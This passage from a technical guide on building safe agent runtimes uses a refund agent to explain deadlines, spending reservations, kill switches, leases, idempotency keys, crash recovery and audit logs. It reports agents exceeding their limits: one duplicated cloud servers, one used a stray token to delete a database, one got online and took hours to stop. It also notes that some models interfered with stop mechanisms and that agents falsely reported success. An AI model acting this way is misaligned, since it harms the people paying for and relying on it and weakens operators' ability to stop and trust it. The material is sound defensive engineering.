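or three hours, not counting pauses between attempts. It gets worse if the software library that contacts the model also makes three attempts of its own each time. Each attempt at a step could then spend 180 seconds on the model, and the total would be seven hours. Few customers with a cracked kettle would wait that long for an answer.

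The runtime therefore needs a deadline for the whole run, which might be five minutes for the refund agent. The runtime sets the finishing time at the start and gives each call its usual limit or the remaining time, whichever is shorter. If 20 seconds remain, a model call gets 20 seconds instead of 60. The runtime should measure time with a clock that only runs forward, because a correction to the ordinary system clock could extend the deadline.

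The runtime should also refuse to start a payment if too little time is left before the deadline for the reply to arrive, because a payment request that times out may still have gone through. A five-minute limit is too short for a $150 refund that is waiting for an employee's approval. The shop can end the run in a "waiting for approval" state, give the employee a separate deadline, and start a new run after the decision.

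### Limits on money

Step limits and deadlines don't reliably limit spending, because a single step can be very expensive. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) gives a first-hand account of one such case. In May 2026, an operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and asked it to scan a hobbyist network called DN42. InfoQ (2026) reports that the agent chose five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, and then repeatedly reapplied the template that created them, duplicating the whole installation. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

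The charges came from the servers, so a limit on what the agent spent on its model would not have prevented this. Ending the run would not have been enough either, because rented servers cost money until somebody deletes them. When the agent requests a server, a sound budget deducts the hourly price multiplied by the longest time the server may exist, and the runtime deletes the server when that time is up. Metere's runtime applies the same idea to supercomputers, deducting the computing time a job requests from a fixed allowance before the job starts.

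Cloud providers offer spending alerts, but these don't stop spending and may never arrive. *Bedrock and a hard place* describes an AWS customer who ran up $30,141.33 in charges for Claude models without an alert from the AWS service that detects unusual costs. That service does not cover purchases through AWS Marketplace, and AWS bills for Claude models through Marketplace. Promotional credits of about $8,000 had also hidden the first weeks of spending. Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that even complete billing data runs roughly a day behind an agent's spending. The runtime therefore has to keep its own count of spending and check it before each purchase.

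Checking the balance before each call works if only one agent is spending. It can fail if an agent starts sub-agents to handle parts of the task at the same time. Suppose five sub-agents share a budget of $5.00 and have spent $4.20, and each one's next call could cost up to $0.30. If the runtime checks the balance for all five at the same moment, it finds $0.80 left each time and allows all five calls. The total can then reach $5.70, even though each check was correct when it was made.

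The solution is to reserve the money first. Let B be the budget, S the amount already spent, R the amount reserved for calls in progress, and m the most that the new call can cost. The runtime allows the call only if

S + R + m ≤ B

and adds m to R in the same indivisible operation, so that no other call can slip in between the check and the reservation. When the call finishes, the runtime removes m from R and adds the actual cost to S. In the example, the first two sub-agents reserve $0.30 each, which brings the total to $4.80. The third would bring it to $5.10, so it has to wait. As long as no call costs more than its reservation, S + R can never exceed B, however many sub-agents there are.

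The runtime can calculate m for a model call from the input's length, the answer's maximum length and the provider's prices. If a call times out, the runtime should keep the reservation until the provider reports the charge. Most answers are much shorter than the maximum, so sub-agents sometimes wait even though the budget would have covered them all. A lower maximum length reduces the waiting but cuts off some long answers.

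Steps and time need the same treatment. If each of an agent's 40 steps can start a sub-agent with 40 steps of its own, the sub-agents can take 1,600 steps, and a second level can add 64,000 more. If all the agents share one counter, the whole run is limited to 40 steps, and the proof still works because every agent's steps lower that counter. Sub-agents should also inherit the run's deadline instead of starting a new one.

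The shop can also use reservations for refunds. A shared daily total can stop fifty refunds of $90, which a $100 limit on each refund would allow.

### Detecting runs that make no progress

A step limit stops a stuck agent only after it has used all its steps. Loop detection can stop it earlier by comparing recent tool calls. A simple rule would end the run if the agent makes the same call with the same arguments and gets the same result three times in a row. The result matters because an agent may have good reason to repeat a call, for example while it waits for a payment to change from "pending" to "sent".

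Repetition alone is a poor sign of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. A rule that stopped runs at the first repeated step would therefore have ended a larger share of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

Loop detection can also miss real loops. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) retells a second-hand story about a four-agent system in which two agents sent each other messages thousands of times a day for eleven days. The company noticed when it received a bill for $47,000. A detector that looks for identical calls would miss such a loop if the wording changed slightly each time. Loop detection can therefore save money, but only the counter and the deadline guarantee that a run ends.

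In the same story, every health check passed throughout because the system was technically running normally. Such checks often rely on a heartbeat, a short signal that a program sends at regular intervals. A watchdog is a separate program that steps in when the heartbeat stops. A runtime needs one because it cannot enforce its own limits after it has crashed or frozen. If the runtime sends a heartbeat every second and the watchdog waits for five missed beats, the watchdog detects a dead runtime within about six seconds.

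The heartbeat should include the current turn number, so that the watchdog can stop the run if that number stays the same for longer than one turn may last. This guards against a common programming mistake, in which one part of the runtime keeps sending heartbeats after the part that runs the loop has frozen. It does not catch two agents exchanging useless messages, because their turn numbers keep rising, so the watchdog should also check the deadline and the maximum number of turns.

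### Choosing limits and recording how runs end

Limits that are too strict stop runs that would have succeeded. To choose a limit, the shop can run the agent under supervision and record how long successful runs take. If it sets the limit so that 99% of them would fit, it will cut off about 100 good runs a day out of 10,000. At 99.9%, it will cut off about 10. Estimating the 99.9% limit takes far more data, since only about one run in a trial of 1,000 would exceed it.

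The shop can also compare the cost of another turn with its likely benefit. If a correct resolution is worth $5 and a turn costs 2 cents, another turn is worth paying for if it has at least a 0.4% chance of finishing the task. This comparison favours fairly generous limits for harmless work such as looking up orders. It is a poor guide for payments, because a long run may also give an agent that is making errors more chances to do damage.

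Once a limit is in force, no recorded run exceeds it, so the limit can look right even if it is too low. The shop can correct for this by letting a small random sample of runs continue to a higher limit. It should also repeat the measurements when the model changes or traffic increases.

In Metere's tests, sixteen agents shared one graphics processor, and some waited minutes for the model to start replying. A default timeout of 120 seconds without output aborted most of the first turns in one test run, although the only problem was the queue. Metere raised the limit to 900 seconds, and in a later run a single request waited up to 670 seconds. Such a long limit for each call makes a deadline for the whole run even more important. Short timeouts can also make the queue longer if the runtime resends requests that time out.

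A warning makes a hard limit less disruptive. When three turns remain, the runtime can add a note to the model's context so the model can write to the customer or pass the complaint to an employee. The model may ignore the warning, so the runtime still needs a plan for runs that hit the limit. Otherwise the agent might pay a refund on its last turn without telling the customer.

What should happen next depends on how the run ended, so the runtime should record one of a fixed set of end states.

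| End state | What leads to it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The payment service confirms the refund and the customer has a reply | Nothing |
| Handed over | The model or a gateway rule passes the complaint to an employee | The employee takes over |
| Waiting for approval | The model proposes a refund above $100 | A new run starts after the decision |
| Limit reached | The run uses up its turns, time or money | An employee takes over, and the shop reviews the limit if this happens often |
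| No progress | The loop detector finds repeated calls and results | An employee takes over, and an engineer looks for the cause |
| Stopped from outside | An operator or the watchdog stops the run | An engineer investigates before any restart |
| Crashed | The runtime fails | The recovery procedure starts |

The record should also show which limit the run reached, what the agent had already done, and which calls had an unknown outcome. A run should be marked "completed" only if its result passes a check, because an agent can finish normally with a wrong answer. In Metere's final test, all 16 agents ended properly and kept their permission to run throughout, but only five reported a result within 1% of what their own simulation had produced.

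### Stopping a run from outside

Halting rules cover only the problems that somebody foresaw. An agent could insult customers in every message while staying within its limits on turns, time and money. An operator therefore needs a way to stop one run, or all of them, at any moment. Some models have interfered with stop mechanisms they could access, so the agent must not have access to this one.

Hemingway's simplest version is a switch stored outside the agent's process, which the runtime reads before every action. It is easy to build, but it cannot interrupt a call that is already hanging, because the runtime reads it only between actions. Hemingway's sample code also treats a missing value as permission to continue, so deleting the switch would leave the agent running. The post itself recommends that controls fail closed, which here means stopping the agent when the runtime cannot read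 the switch.

A full stop has five steps.

1. **Refuse new actions.** The gateway rejects every further tool call from the run. This takes effect immediately and does not need the agent's cooperation. It is also easy to reverse, so an operator can do it on mere suspicion.
2. **Revoke credentials.** The agent may have found a way around the gateway, like the coding agent that used a stray access token to delete PocketOS's database. Some services accept a token until it expires even after its owner has cancelled it, so tokens should have short lives.
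3. **Kill the whole process tree.** The agent's process may have started other processes, which may have started more. The runtime has to find and end all of them.
4. **Confirm that everything has stopped.** The operator checks that the processes are gone, that the payment service is receiving no new requests, and that no rented server is still running.
5. **Preserve the state.** The operator saves the record of the run, the model's context and any files the agent changed before anyone restarts or cleans up the system. If some evidence exists only in memory, the operator should pause the processes and copy it before killing them.

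The third step is difficult. On Linux, a runtime can send a stop signal to a whole group of related processes. When Metere tested this on agents that had launched simulations, the signal stopped the agents but not the simulations, which the launching software had placed in a separate session. The runtime now traces the tree of processes, from each one to those it started. It must do this before killing anything, because a process whose parent has died gets a new parent and drops out of the tree. It also pauses the whole tree and lists it again before the kill, so that no process can start another one that escapes.

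This method stopped agents quickly. When Metere simulated the loss of the hardware security key belonging to one of 16 agents, that agent's simulation ended 58 milliseconds later and the other 15 agents kept running. The figure is approximate because the test program checked only every 100 milliseconds, and everything ran on a single machine, without the network delays of a real supercomputer. When Metere disconnected a physical key, the first process ended after 293 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 seconds in an earlier run. The runtime checks the key only about once a second, so most of the delay was probably spent waiting for the next check.

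An early version of the software also had trouble confirming stops. It killed the affected process but shut down before its report reached the rest of the system, so the dead process's permission to act stayed valid until it expired. The supervising program now waits until the system records the removal or a time limit passes.

### Permissions that expire unless renewed

A stop order can get lost, and the person who should send it may be asleep. A lease avoids both problems. It is a short-term permission to run that expires unless something outside the agent renews it. If no renewal arrives, the agent stops, so a broken connection has the same effect as a stop order.

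In Metere's runtime, a group of coordinating programs grants each agent a lease in response to a signed heartbeat. The runtime counts the lease from when it sent the heartbeat, not from when the answer arrived, and subtracts a safety margin, so the agent's permission always ends before the coordinators expect it to, even if the answer arrives late.

To test the arrangement, Metere shut down two of the four coordinators, which left too few to renew any lease. All 16 agents paused 7.8 to 7.9 seconds later, when their 10-second leases ran out. The four simulations running at the time also paused. No agent sent a request to the model while all of them were paused. The agents resumed about two seconds after the coordinators came back, and all 16 later exited on their own.

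The shop could do something similar with the credential for its payment service. The credential would be valid for 60 seconds, and a separate program would renew it every 20 seconds unless an operator had ordered a stop. Because the payment service rejects an expired credential, refunds would stop even if the agent's process ignored every signal. At worst, they would continue for 60 seconds after the operator ordered the stop.

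However, if the renewal program fails, healthy agents stop too. With these numbers, the agents can keep running through an outage of up to 40 seconds, because a lease always has at least that long left when the next renewal is due. A 30-second lease would halve the longest delay before a stop, but an outage of more than 10 seconds could then interrupt every refund.

### How much damage a late stop allows

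The harm an agent can do before it stops depends on how fast it can act and how long the stop takes. If the gateway allows at most r actions a minute, the stop takes effect t minutes after the trouble starts, k actions are already in progress at that point, and each action can do at most h of harm, then

total harm ≤ h × (r × t + k).

The time t includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the stop, which can differ greatly in length. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that during an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, an alert fired after about 12 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop did not work as expected, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

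With the same delays, the shop's agent would have 162 minutes to do harm. If the gateway allows 10 refunds a minute across all runs, of up to $100 each, the agent could pay out up to $162,000, plus any refunds in progress. OpenAI has since introduced a mechanism that stops the output of models in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the shop could stop its agent 35 seconds after the alert, the maximum would fall to about $12,600. Nearly all of that would come from the 12 minutes before the alert, so the shop would gain more from detecting the problem faster than from stopping the agent even faster. It would also need regular drills to confirm that it could still stop the agent within 35 seconds.

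A lower rate limit reduces the damage as effectively as a shorter delay, and it works even if nobody notices the problem. But the shop handles about seven complaints a minute on average, so a limit much below 10 would delay honest refunds at busy times.

The formula is useful only if h is small. PocketOS lost its database and backups to a single call in nine seconds. Even a 35-second stop would have come too late, so the gateway has to refuse calls like this before they run.

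## Retries and crash recovery without repeated actions

The refund agent's runtime sends the payment service a request to refund $60 and gets no reply before the timeout. The request may have been lost, so the customer has no money. The service may have paid, and only its reply was lost. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the service will pay it a minute from now. The timeout alone doesn't show which of these happened.

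A better model cannot reason its way out of this. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, states the problem formally. Let h and h′ be two possible histories, Γ(h) what the agent can observe of h, and A(h) the set of next steps that are safe after h. The agent is stuck if

Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

The shop can't tell whether the refund went out or got lost, and no next step is safe in both cases. Resending it could refund the customer twice, and giving up could leave the customer without a refund. The shop can solve this by finding out which happened or by making one next step safe either way.

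### At most once and at least once

A runtime that never repeats a request provides at-most-once execution. If the request issues a refund, no customer gets two, but some get none. A runtime that repeats the request until it receives a confirmation provides at-least-once execution, and some customers get two refunds. Shops want exactly-once execution, but the runtime cannot provide it alone, because when no confirmation arrives, it must decide whether to resend the request without knowing whether the refund was issued.

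The usual solution is for the runtime to send each request at least once and for the receiver to ignore repeats. The runtime attaches an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same each time it resends the request, and the payment service stores the keys it has received. The payment company Stripe, for example, returns the original result if a key is repeated with the same details and an error if the details differ.

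*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that, without a key, checking the list of recent refunds and resending only if the refund is missing cannot always work. Suppose any recovery rule that relies only on what the runtime observes always gets a lost refund paid within T minutes. It must then send a second request within T minutes. Now suppose the first request is not lost but delayed for much longer than T. Until it arrives, the runtime observes exactly what it would have observed if the request had been lost, so it sends a second request here too. When the first request finally arrives, the customer is refunded twice, for a total of $120.

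The proof does not apply if the service guarantees a maximum delay, because the runtime can wait that long before it checks. In Li's simulations, where delayed requests always took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When software automatically attached a key to every action, 94% of runs gave the right result, and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

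Li also tested how well nine models cope on their own, in 25,930 simulated runs. When the reply got lost, six stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. But when the request was still on its way, the stronger models repeated the action in 56% of runs, and when the network delivered one request twice, the action happened twice in 74%. A double delivery produces no error, so only a key sent with the original request can help. Across four of the models, offering keys on every action cut duplicates from 28% to 4% of runs.

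A key prevents duplicates only if the receiving service recognises it. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models on twelve business workflows and dropped the replies to their actions. Attaching keys to every action reduced the share of runs with duplicates only from 53% to 45%, because just three of the twelve services recognised keys. Those three had no duplicates. Before relying on keys, the shop should send the same keyed refund request twice to its payment provider's test system and count the refunds.

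### Recording the intent and the outcome

Idempotency keys make it safe to retry a request when the reply is lost, but the runtime can also crash and lose its record of having sent the request. It therefore needs to keep that record on disk and write the entries in a fixed order.

1. **Record the intent.** Before sending anything, the runtime saves the complaint, the order item, the amount, any approval and a new key. It marks the record "prepared".
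2. **Send with the key.** The runtime changes the mark to "sent" just before the request leaves.
3. **Record the outcome.** When the reply arrives, the runtime saves it and marks the record "paid" or "refused".
4. **Ask before acting again.** After a crash, the runtime looks for records without an outcome and asks the payment service what happened to each key.

The table shows what happens after a crash at each point. The naive runtime keeps no record, so after a restart it processes the complaint again and sends a new request without a key.

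| Moment of the crash | Has the service paid? | Record after the restart | Naive retry | Recovery with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intent is on disk | No | None | Pays once | Continue the run |
| Before the request leaves | No | Prepared | Pays once | Send with the saved key |
| While the request is travelling | Not yet | Sent | Pays twice | The service finds nothing, so resend with the same key |
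| After payment, before the outcome is on disk | Yes | Sent | Pays twice | The service finds the refund, so record it |
| After the outcome is on disk, before the model receives it | Yes | Paid | Pays twice | Give the model the saved result |

The naive retry is right in the first two rows only by luck. The runtime should resend with the original key even when the service reports no refund, because a delayed request may still arrive, as in the third row. If it does, the service recognises the key and ignores the delayed request.

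Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these steps by crashing a small runtime and disturbing it in other ways, in 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. In 200 trials with a crash after the action or a repeated delivery, the complete runtime never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so 117 times. Among the versions with some protections removed, one used keys and records but did not query the receiving system after a crash. It also produced no duplicates, but in all 100 trials with a crash just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. In the shop example, the customer would already have the money while an employee was still investigating whether it had been sent.

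The complete runtime handled only 42 actions a second on Linux, compared with 319 for the simplest version, and three a second on a Windows machine with an external disk. Even three a second would be plenty for the shop, which handles one complaint every nine seconds on average. A more serious problem appeared when Xu prevented the runtime from saving evidence of an action. The runtime then failed closed, meaning it did not mark the action as finished, and this left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. The shop needs somebody to clear any such backlog. The trials reused only 24 cases, and Xu built the receiving system. The results therefore show that the steps work with a receiver that handles keys correctly, but they don't give a failure rate for real payment services.

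Recovery may also leave two runtimes working on the same complaint, if a watchdog replaces a runtime that was only frozen and the original then resumes. A common protection is to number each start and have the database reject writes from any runtime with an older number. The original runtime could still send a request it had already prepared, so both runtimes must use the key in the shared record.

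### One key for each action

When an ordinary program retries a request, it sends an exact copy, but an agent may phrase the request differently. For example, the model might propose a refund with the reason "kettle arrived cracked" and, after a timeout, propose the same refund with the reason "damaged in delivery".

This matters if the software calculates the key from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper around tools that checks whether an action has taken effect before retrying it. The wrapper calculates its key from the agent's name, the type of action, the full content of the request and the time, rounded to an interval. It reuses this key for its own retries. But if the model proposes the same refund again in different words, or the runtime recalculates the key in the next interval,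 the key changes and the payment service treats the request as new. Two separate refunds can also get the same key. If a customer is owed two $60 refunds for two identical cracked kettles, and both requests have the same content and fall in the same interval, the customer receives only one refund.

The runtime should instead create the key when the model first proposes the action, and tie it to the complaint, the item in the order, and the type of action, in this case a refund. If the model later proposes a refund for the same item, the gateway finds the existing record. It returns the saved result if the refund finished, or resends the original request with the same key and wording if the refund is unresolved. If the model asks for $50 instead of $60, the gateway should hold the new request until it knows what happened to the first. Two cracked kettles count as two items, so each gets its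 own key.

The runtime should set the idempotency key for each action, not the model. In Li's tests, where keys were available for every action, agents re-sent a delayed request with its original key 432 times without causing a duplicate. In 56 cases the agent had sent the first attempt without a key, and 68% of those ended in duplicates. Twice the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the action happened twice. Li recommends that the runtime fix one key for each intended action and overwrite any key the model supplies.

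### Replaying a run

After a crash, the runtime also has to restore the conversation with the model. Restarting the complaint is dangerous because the model may decide differently. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) cites a report in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. If the agent refunded the kettle just before the crash, the model might offer a replacement after the restart, and the customer would get both. An idempotency key would not prevent this, because a replacement is a different action from a refund.

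The runtime should save each model output before acting on it. To recover from a crash, it goes through the saved turns in order, reusing the saved outputs and tool results instead of calling the model or the tools again. If it reaches a refund with no saved result, it checks with the payment service whether the refund went through. It calls the model only when it reaches the first turn with no saved output. If the crash happened during a model call, repeating that call is harmless apart from the cost, because the runtime had not yet acted on the output.

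If a conflict forces a database to abandon a piece of work, it can usually recover by running the same program again. An agent runtime cannot do this because, as Zhang points out, an agent's work has no fixed program to rerun, and the model would write a new one. The runtime must instead undo the abandoned work, compensate for it, or contain its effects from the start.

Replaying a long run can be slow, so many runtimes save checkpoints, which are copies of the run's state at one moment. Restoring a checkpoint does not undo anything outside the runtime. If the shop restores a copy from before the refund, the model's context will not include the refund, so the model will probably propose it again. The intent and outcome records must stay outside the checkpoint so that the gateway still finds the earlier payment.

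Durable execution engines automate much of this, but their guarantees are limited when a workflow calls outside services. The programmer writes the workflow as ordinary code, and the engine saves each step's result so that it can continue after a crash. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) explains that a proof about Microsoft's engine Durable Functions excludes calls to outside services because repeated attempts can cause visible duplicates. ExoFlow, a research system, requires each outside step to be safe to repeat or to have an undo step that is safe to repeat. An engine can ensure that the shop's own database counts a refund once, but the payment service still has to recognise the key.

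### A runtime that does not resend

Agent libOS, the runtime Yingqi Zhang built, is stricter. Before an outside action, it saves the intent and reserves any limited-use approvals and computing resources the action needs. It checks the permissions again just before sending the request, then classifies the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. If it crashes and cannot show that the request was never sent, the outcome stays unknown and the runtime does not send the request again. It may look for a receipt only if the programmer supplied a routine for that service.

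An action with an unknown outcome also uses up its approval. If an employee approved one $150 refund and the runtime crashed after sending it, the same approval cannot authorise a second payment. The runtime must therefore investigate unresolved actions before it releases any reserved approvals.

In the crash tests, Zhang stopped the runtime at six points in the process while a separate log recorded what the outside service received. To pass, the runtime had to contact the service no more than once, use a receipt where one existed, flag unknown cases for a person, and reach the same state after a second restart. It passed all six cases and one additional one. In a scale test, the runtime started with 100,000 recorded outside actions, 1,000 of them unfinished, and settled all 1,000. Zhang did not set a time limit for this test.

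Another test ran a real model three times on each of four kinds of task. In one task, which was close to the shop's, the agent worked in a simulated customer portal, ignored a malicious instruction, took in a new requirement after a restart, and issued one partial refund with a key. All twelve runs succeeded, but three refund runs are very few. An agent that failed 63% of the time would still pass all three about 5% of the time. The crash tests are stronger evidence, but they show that the code handles six situations correctly, not how often other situations arise.

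Zhang does not claim exactly-once execution. Refusing to resend a request is the right default when a service has no idempotency keys or nobody has tested them. For a payment service that reliably recognises keys, refusing would delay refunds unnecessarily, because resending with the same key is safe.

### How much recovery features help agents

Wang measured how much such features help an agent. The benchmark, AFT-Bench, keeps the task, model, starting data and injected failure the same and changes only what the tools offer. Wang tested Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Five of the seven main comparisons concern recovery and verification.

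| Failure | Feature added | Change in percentage points | 95% interval | Pairs of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short interruption | Resuming the same call | Recovery up 100 | 100 to 100 | 72 |
| The process loses its memory | Saved state | Recovery up 100 | 100 to 100 | 72 |
| The reply gets lost after the action | Protection against repeats | Duplicates down 56.9 | 37.5 to 76.4 | 72 |
| Data or permissions change before the action | A check at the moment of acting | Unsafe actions down 50.0 | 30.6 to 68.1 | 72 |
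| The reported result is wrong | Checking the real result | False final reports down 27.8 | 18.1 to 37.5 | 144 |

The two results of 100 points are less impressive than they look because the test designs almost guarantee them. One test interrupts a call and compares agents that can resume it with agents that cannot. The other deletes the agent's working state and compares agents that have a saved copy with agents that do not. The result for duplicates is more informative because a careful model could have avoided some duplicates without help. When Wang repeated the safety tests with a database that saves its data to disk, the weaker tools led to nine duplicates and three unsafe actions, and the stronger tools led to none of either.

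Checking the real result reduced false final reports by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen. It made no difference for GPT, which already reported cautiously. A shop that leaves out the check because its model is cautious would depend on every later model being equally cautious. Wang triggered each failure deliberately, so these figures don't show how often a real shop would benefit.

A safety feature can also make an agent less careful. Li tested a wrapper that told the model it would check before repeating any action. With this wrapper, GPT-6 Sol asked a person for help in 3% of runs with delayed requests, down from 12%. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the wrapper's check could not detect a request that was still on its way. The runtime should tell the model that the outcome is unknown without promising to resolve it. It should also take the final status from its own records,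 since agents in Li's main experiment reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had repeated an action.

### Compensating for what cannot be undone

Some tasks need several actions, and a later one may fail after earlier ones have succeeded. To send a replacement kettle, the agent might reserve one from stock, book a courier and write to the customer. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed handling such sequences as sagas, in which each step has a compensating action. If the courier booking fails, the runtime releases the reserved kettle. If several steps have succeeded before the failure, the runtime usually compensates for them in reverse order.

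Compensation does not undo every effect of the original action. A customer who is charged twice and then refunded one payment may have paid an overdraft fee in between, and Li counts such a case as a duplicate even after the correction. Some actions have no real compensation. The shop can send a second email to correct the first, but the customer still knows what the first one disclosed. The runtime should therefore run irreversible steps last, after every other step that might fail has succeeded.

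Compensating for an action with an unknown outcome can cause new harm. If the shop assumes it paid twice and takes back $60, but the second payment never went out, the customer loses a refund they were owed. Before compensating, the runtime has to establish what happened. The compensating action can also time out or crash halfway, which Sah and colleagues list as a separate type of failure. It therefore needs its own intent record, key and outcome record.

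### A retry rule for each kind of action

Before choosing a rule, the runtime has to interpret the error. If the service reports that it was too busy to accept the request, the runtime can retry after a pause. If the service reports an invalid order number, the same request will fail again. A timeout leaves the outcome unknown, as does a general server error, which the service may send even after completing the action. In Li's tests, the stronger models repeated actions in 8% of runs where the service completed the action but returned a server error, compared with 0.5% of runs where the reply was lost and the request timed out.

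If the outcome is unknown, the rule depends on what a repeat would do.

| Kind of action | Example | Rule when the outcome is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up an order | Retry after a pause, up to a fixed number of attempts |
| Repeatable write | Refund through a service that recognises keys, or set an order's status to "refunded" | Resend with the same key and details until confirmed or out of time, then leave it to recovery |
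| Non-repeatable write | Add $60 of store credit in a system without keys | Check first. Resend only if the action is absent and the service's maximum delay has passed. Otherwise ask an employee |
| Irreversible act | Send an email through a service without keys | Do not resend automatically. Look for proof that it went out, and let an employee decide if there is none |

These classes differ from the grades of harm the shop assigned to its tools earlier. A refund is hard to get back but safe to repeat with a working key. A service can also make a write repeatable by attaching a condition, such as "refund this item only if nobody has refunded it yet". When Xu dropped or delayed replies, the simpler runtimes repeated every ordinary action but none of the conditional ones, because the receiving system rejected the second attempt.

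The runtime has to apply these rules itself, because models do not reliably take more care when a mistake is permanent. In Li's tests, agents repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of runs and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The shop should also switch off automatic retries in its software libraries for the last two classes. When Li simulated a library that silently resent failed requests, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

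Each tool therefore needs a label stating its class, whether it accepts keys and how to check its result. Xiaofei Zhang argues that tools should declare these properties so that the runtime can enforce them independently of the model. Labels can be wrong or missing. The safest default is to treat an unlabelled tool as irreversible, though the shop may then have to resolve some harmless timeouts by hand until somebody adds the label.

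## Logs and audit trails

A runtime keeps intent and outcome records so that it can recover from a crash. The refund agent's third guarantee also requires an audit trail, which means that no action may go ahead without a record from which someone outside the shop could reconstruct what the agent did and who authorized it. Most software logs fall well short of this standard.

### Debugging, monitoring and accountability

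Engineers use a debugging log to find out why something went wrong. They want a lot of detail but don't need it for every run, because a recurring fault will show up in a sample of one run in ten. Zhong and Zhu want each run to leave eight classes of evidence, including the context the model received, the diagnosis of failures and any human help. They treat human help as a sign of what the runtime lacks. If a person has to tell the agent which file to open, for example, the part of the runtime that selects context needs work.

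A monitoring log feeds charts and alerts. If refunds double, an operator wants to know within minutes, and counts are usually enough for that.

An audit trail is for auditors, courts and customers who dispute a refund, and they often need it months later. If the company records only a random one in ten runs, there is a 90% chance that the disputed run is missing. These readers may distrust the company that kept the record, so the company has to show that nobody altered it. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European committee's version of a draft international standard on AI logging, requires organisations to take these different purposes into account when they protect logged information.

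### The minimum record for one tool call

Suppose a customer reports that a $150 coffee machine has stopped working. The first run proposes a refund and ends in the state "waiting for approval". An employee approves the refund, and a second run pays it. The table shows the minimum record for that payment.

| Field | What the runtime records | Record for the $150 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Run and parent | The run, whatever started it, and the number of the call | Run 5202, started by run 5187, call 3 |
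| Order and time | A counter that rises by one with each entry, and the time with its time zone | Entry 48,213, 2026-12-04T14:03:22.417Z |
| Identity | The agent and the person it acts for | Refund agent, for customer 881 |
| Versions | The exact model, its settings and instructions, the tool descriptions and the gateway's rules | Model build 6.2-1104, configuration 37, gateway rules 14 |
| Inputs seen | A fingerprint of everything the model received, and where the full text is | Context 5202-3, in restricted storage |
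| Proposed action | The tool call exactly as the model wrote it, and the idempotency key the runtime added | Refund order 7712, item 1, $150, key 7712-1-refund |
| Gateway decision | Allowed or refused, and the rule behind it | Allowed, rule 4: above $100 only with approval |
| Approver | Who approved what, and when | Employee 31, 14:02:50, $150 for order 7712, item 1 |
| Result | The outside service's reply, in a second entry | Entry 48,215: paid, payment reference 90417 |

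The counter is necessary because clocks on different systems can differ. If the approval system's clock is 40 seconds fast, the approval will be stamped 14:03:30 and appear to come after the payment. The gateway can avoid this confusion by giving the approval its own numbered entry when checking it. The CEN draft recommends that entries follow the order of events where technically feasible and requires the provider to justify the accuracy of its timestamps.

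The log has to name the person who gave the approval. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticises companies that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It calls for the reviewer's name, their authority to decide and what triggers their intervention. A log entry such as "approved by customer service" would not meet that standard.

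The shop should log refused proposals too. They are the best source for m, the share of runs in which the model proposes a bad payment, and the shop needs m for its failure budget. The shop should also record when a request for approval expires without an answer, because the absence of an expected event can be important. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a separate European draft on logging, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen.

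Storage is rarely an obstacle. With 10,000 runs a day, four tool calls per run and 30 kilobytes of text per call, the shop would store 1.2 gigabytes a day. Six months of logs would take up about 220 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

### Writing the record before acting

The gateway should write the log entries, because every tool call passes through it. If logging were left to the model or to each tool, the model might fail to log an action, or a programmer could add a tool that has no logging.

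1. The gateway checks the proposed call and writes an entry with its decision.
2. It waits until the log store confirms that the entry is on disk.
3. It sends the request to the payment service.
4. It writes the result as a second entry.

If the confirmation in the second step does not arrive, the gateway fails closed and refuses the action. Let A(t) be the set of actions the gateway has carried out by time t and L(t) the set of actions with an entry. The procedure then guarantees that

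A(t) ⊆ L(t) at every time t.

The runtime must never act before the log store confirms the entry for that action. A monitor can enforce this rule because it only forbids something. An entry does not prove that the action happened, because the runtime may crash after the confirmation but before it acts. An action can also end up with no entry if the log store confirms entries that it holds only in memory. For example, a power cut could erase the entry for a payment that has already gone through.

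The gateway cannot protect the result entry in the same way, because the payment has already happened by then. It can, however, keep the result on its own disk and block the run from taking further actions until the log store accepts the result.

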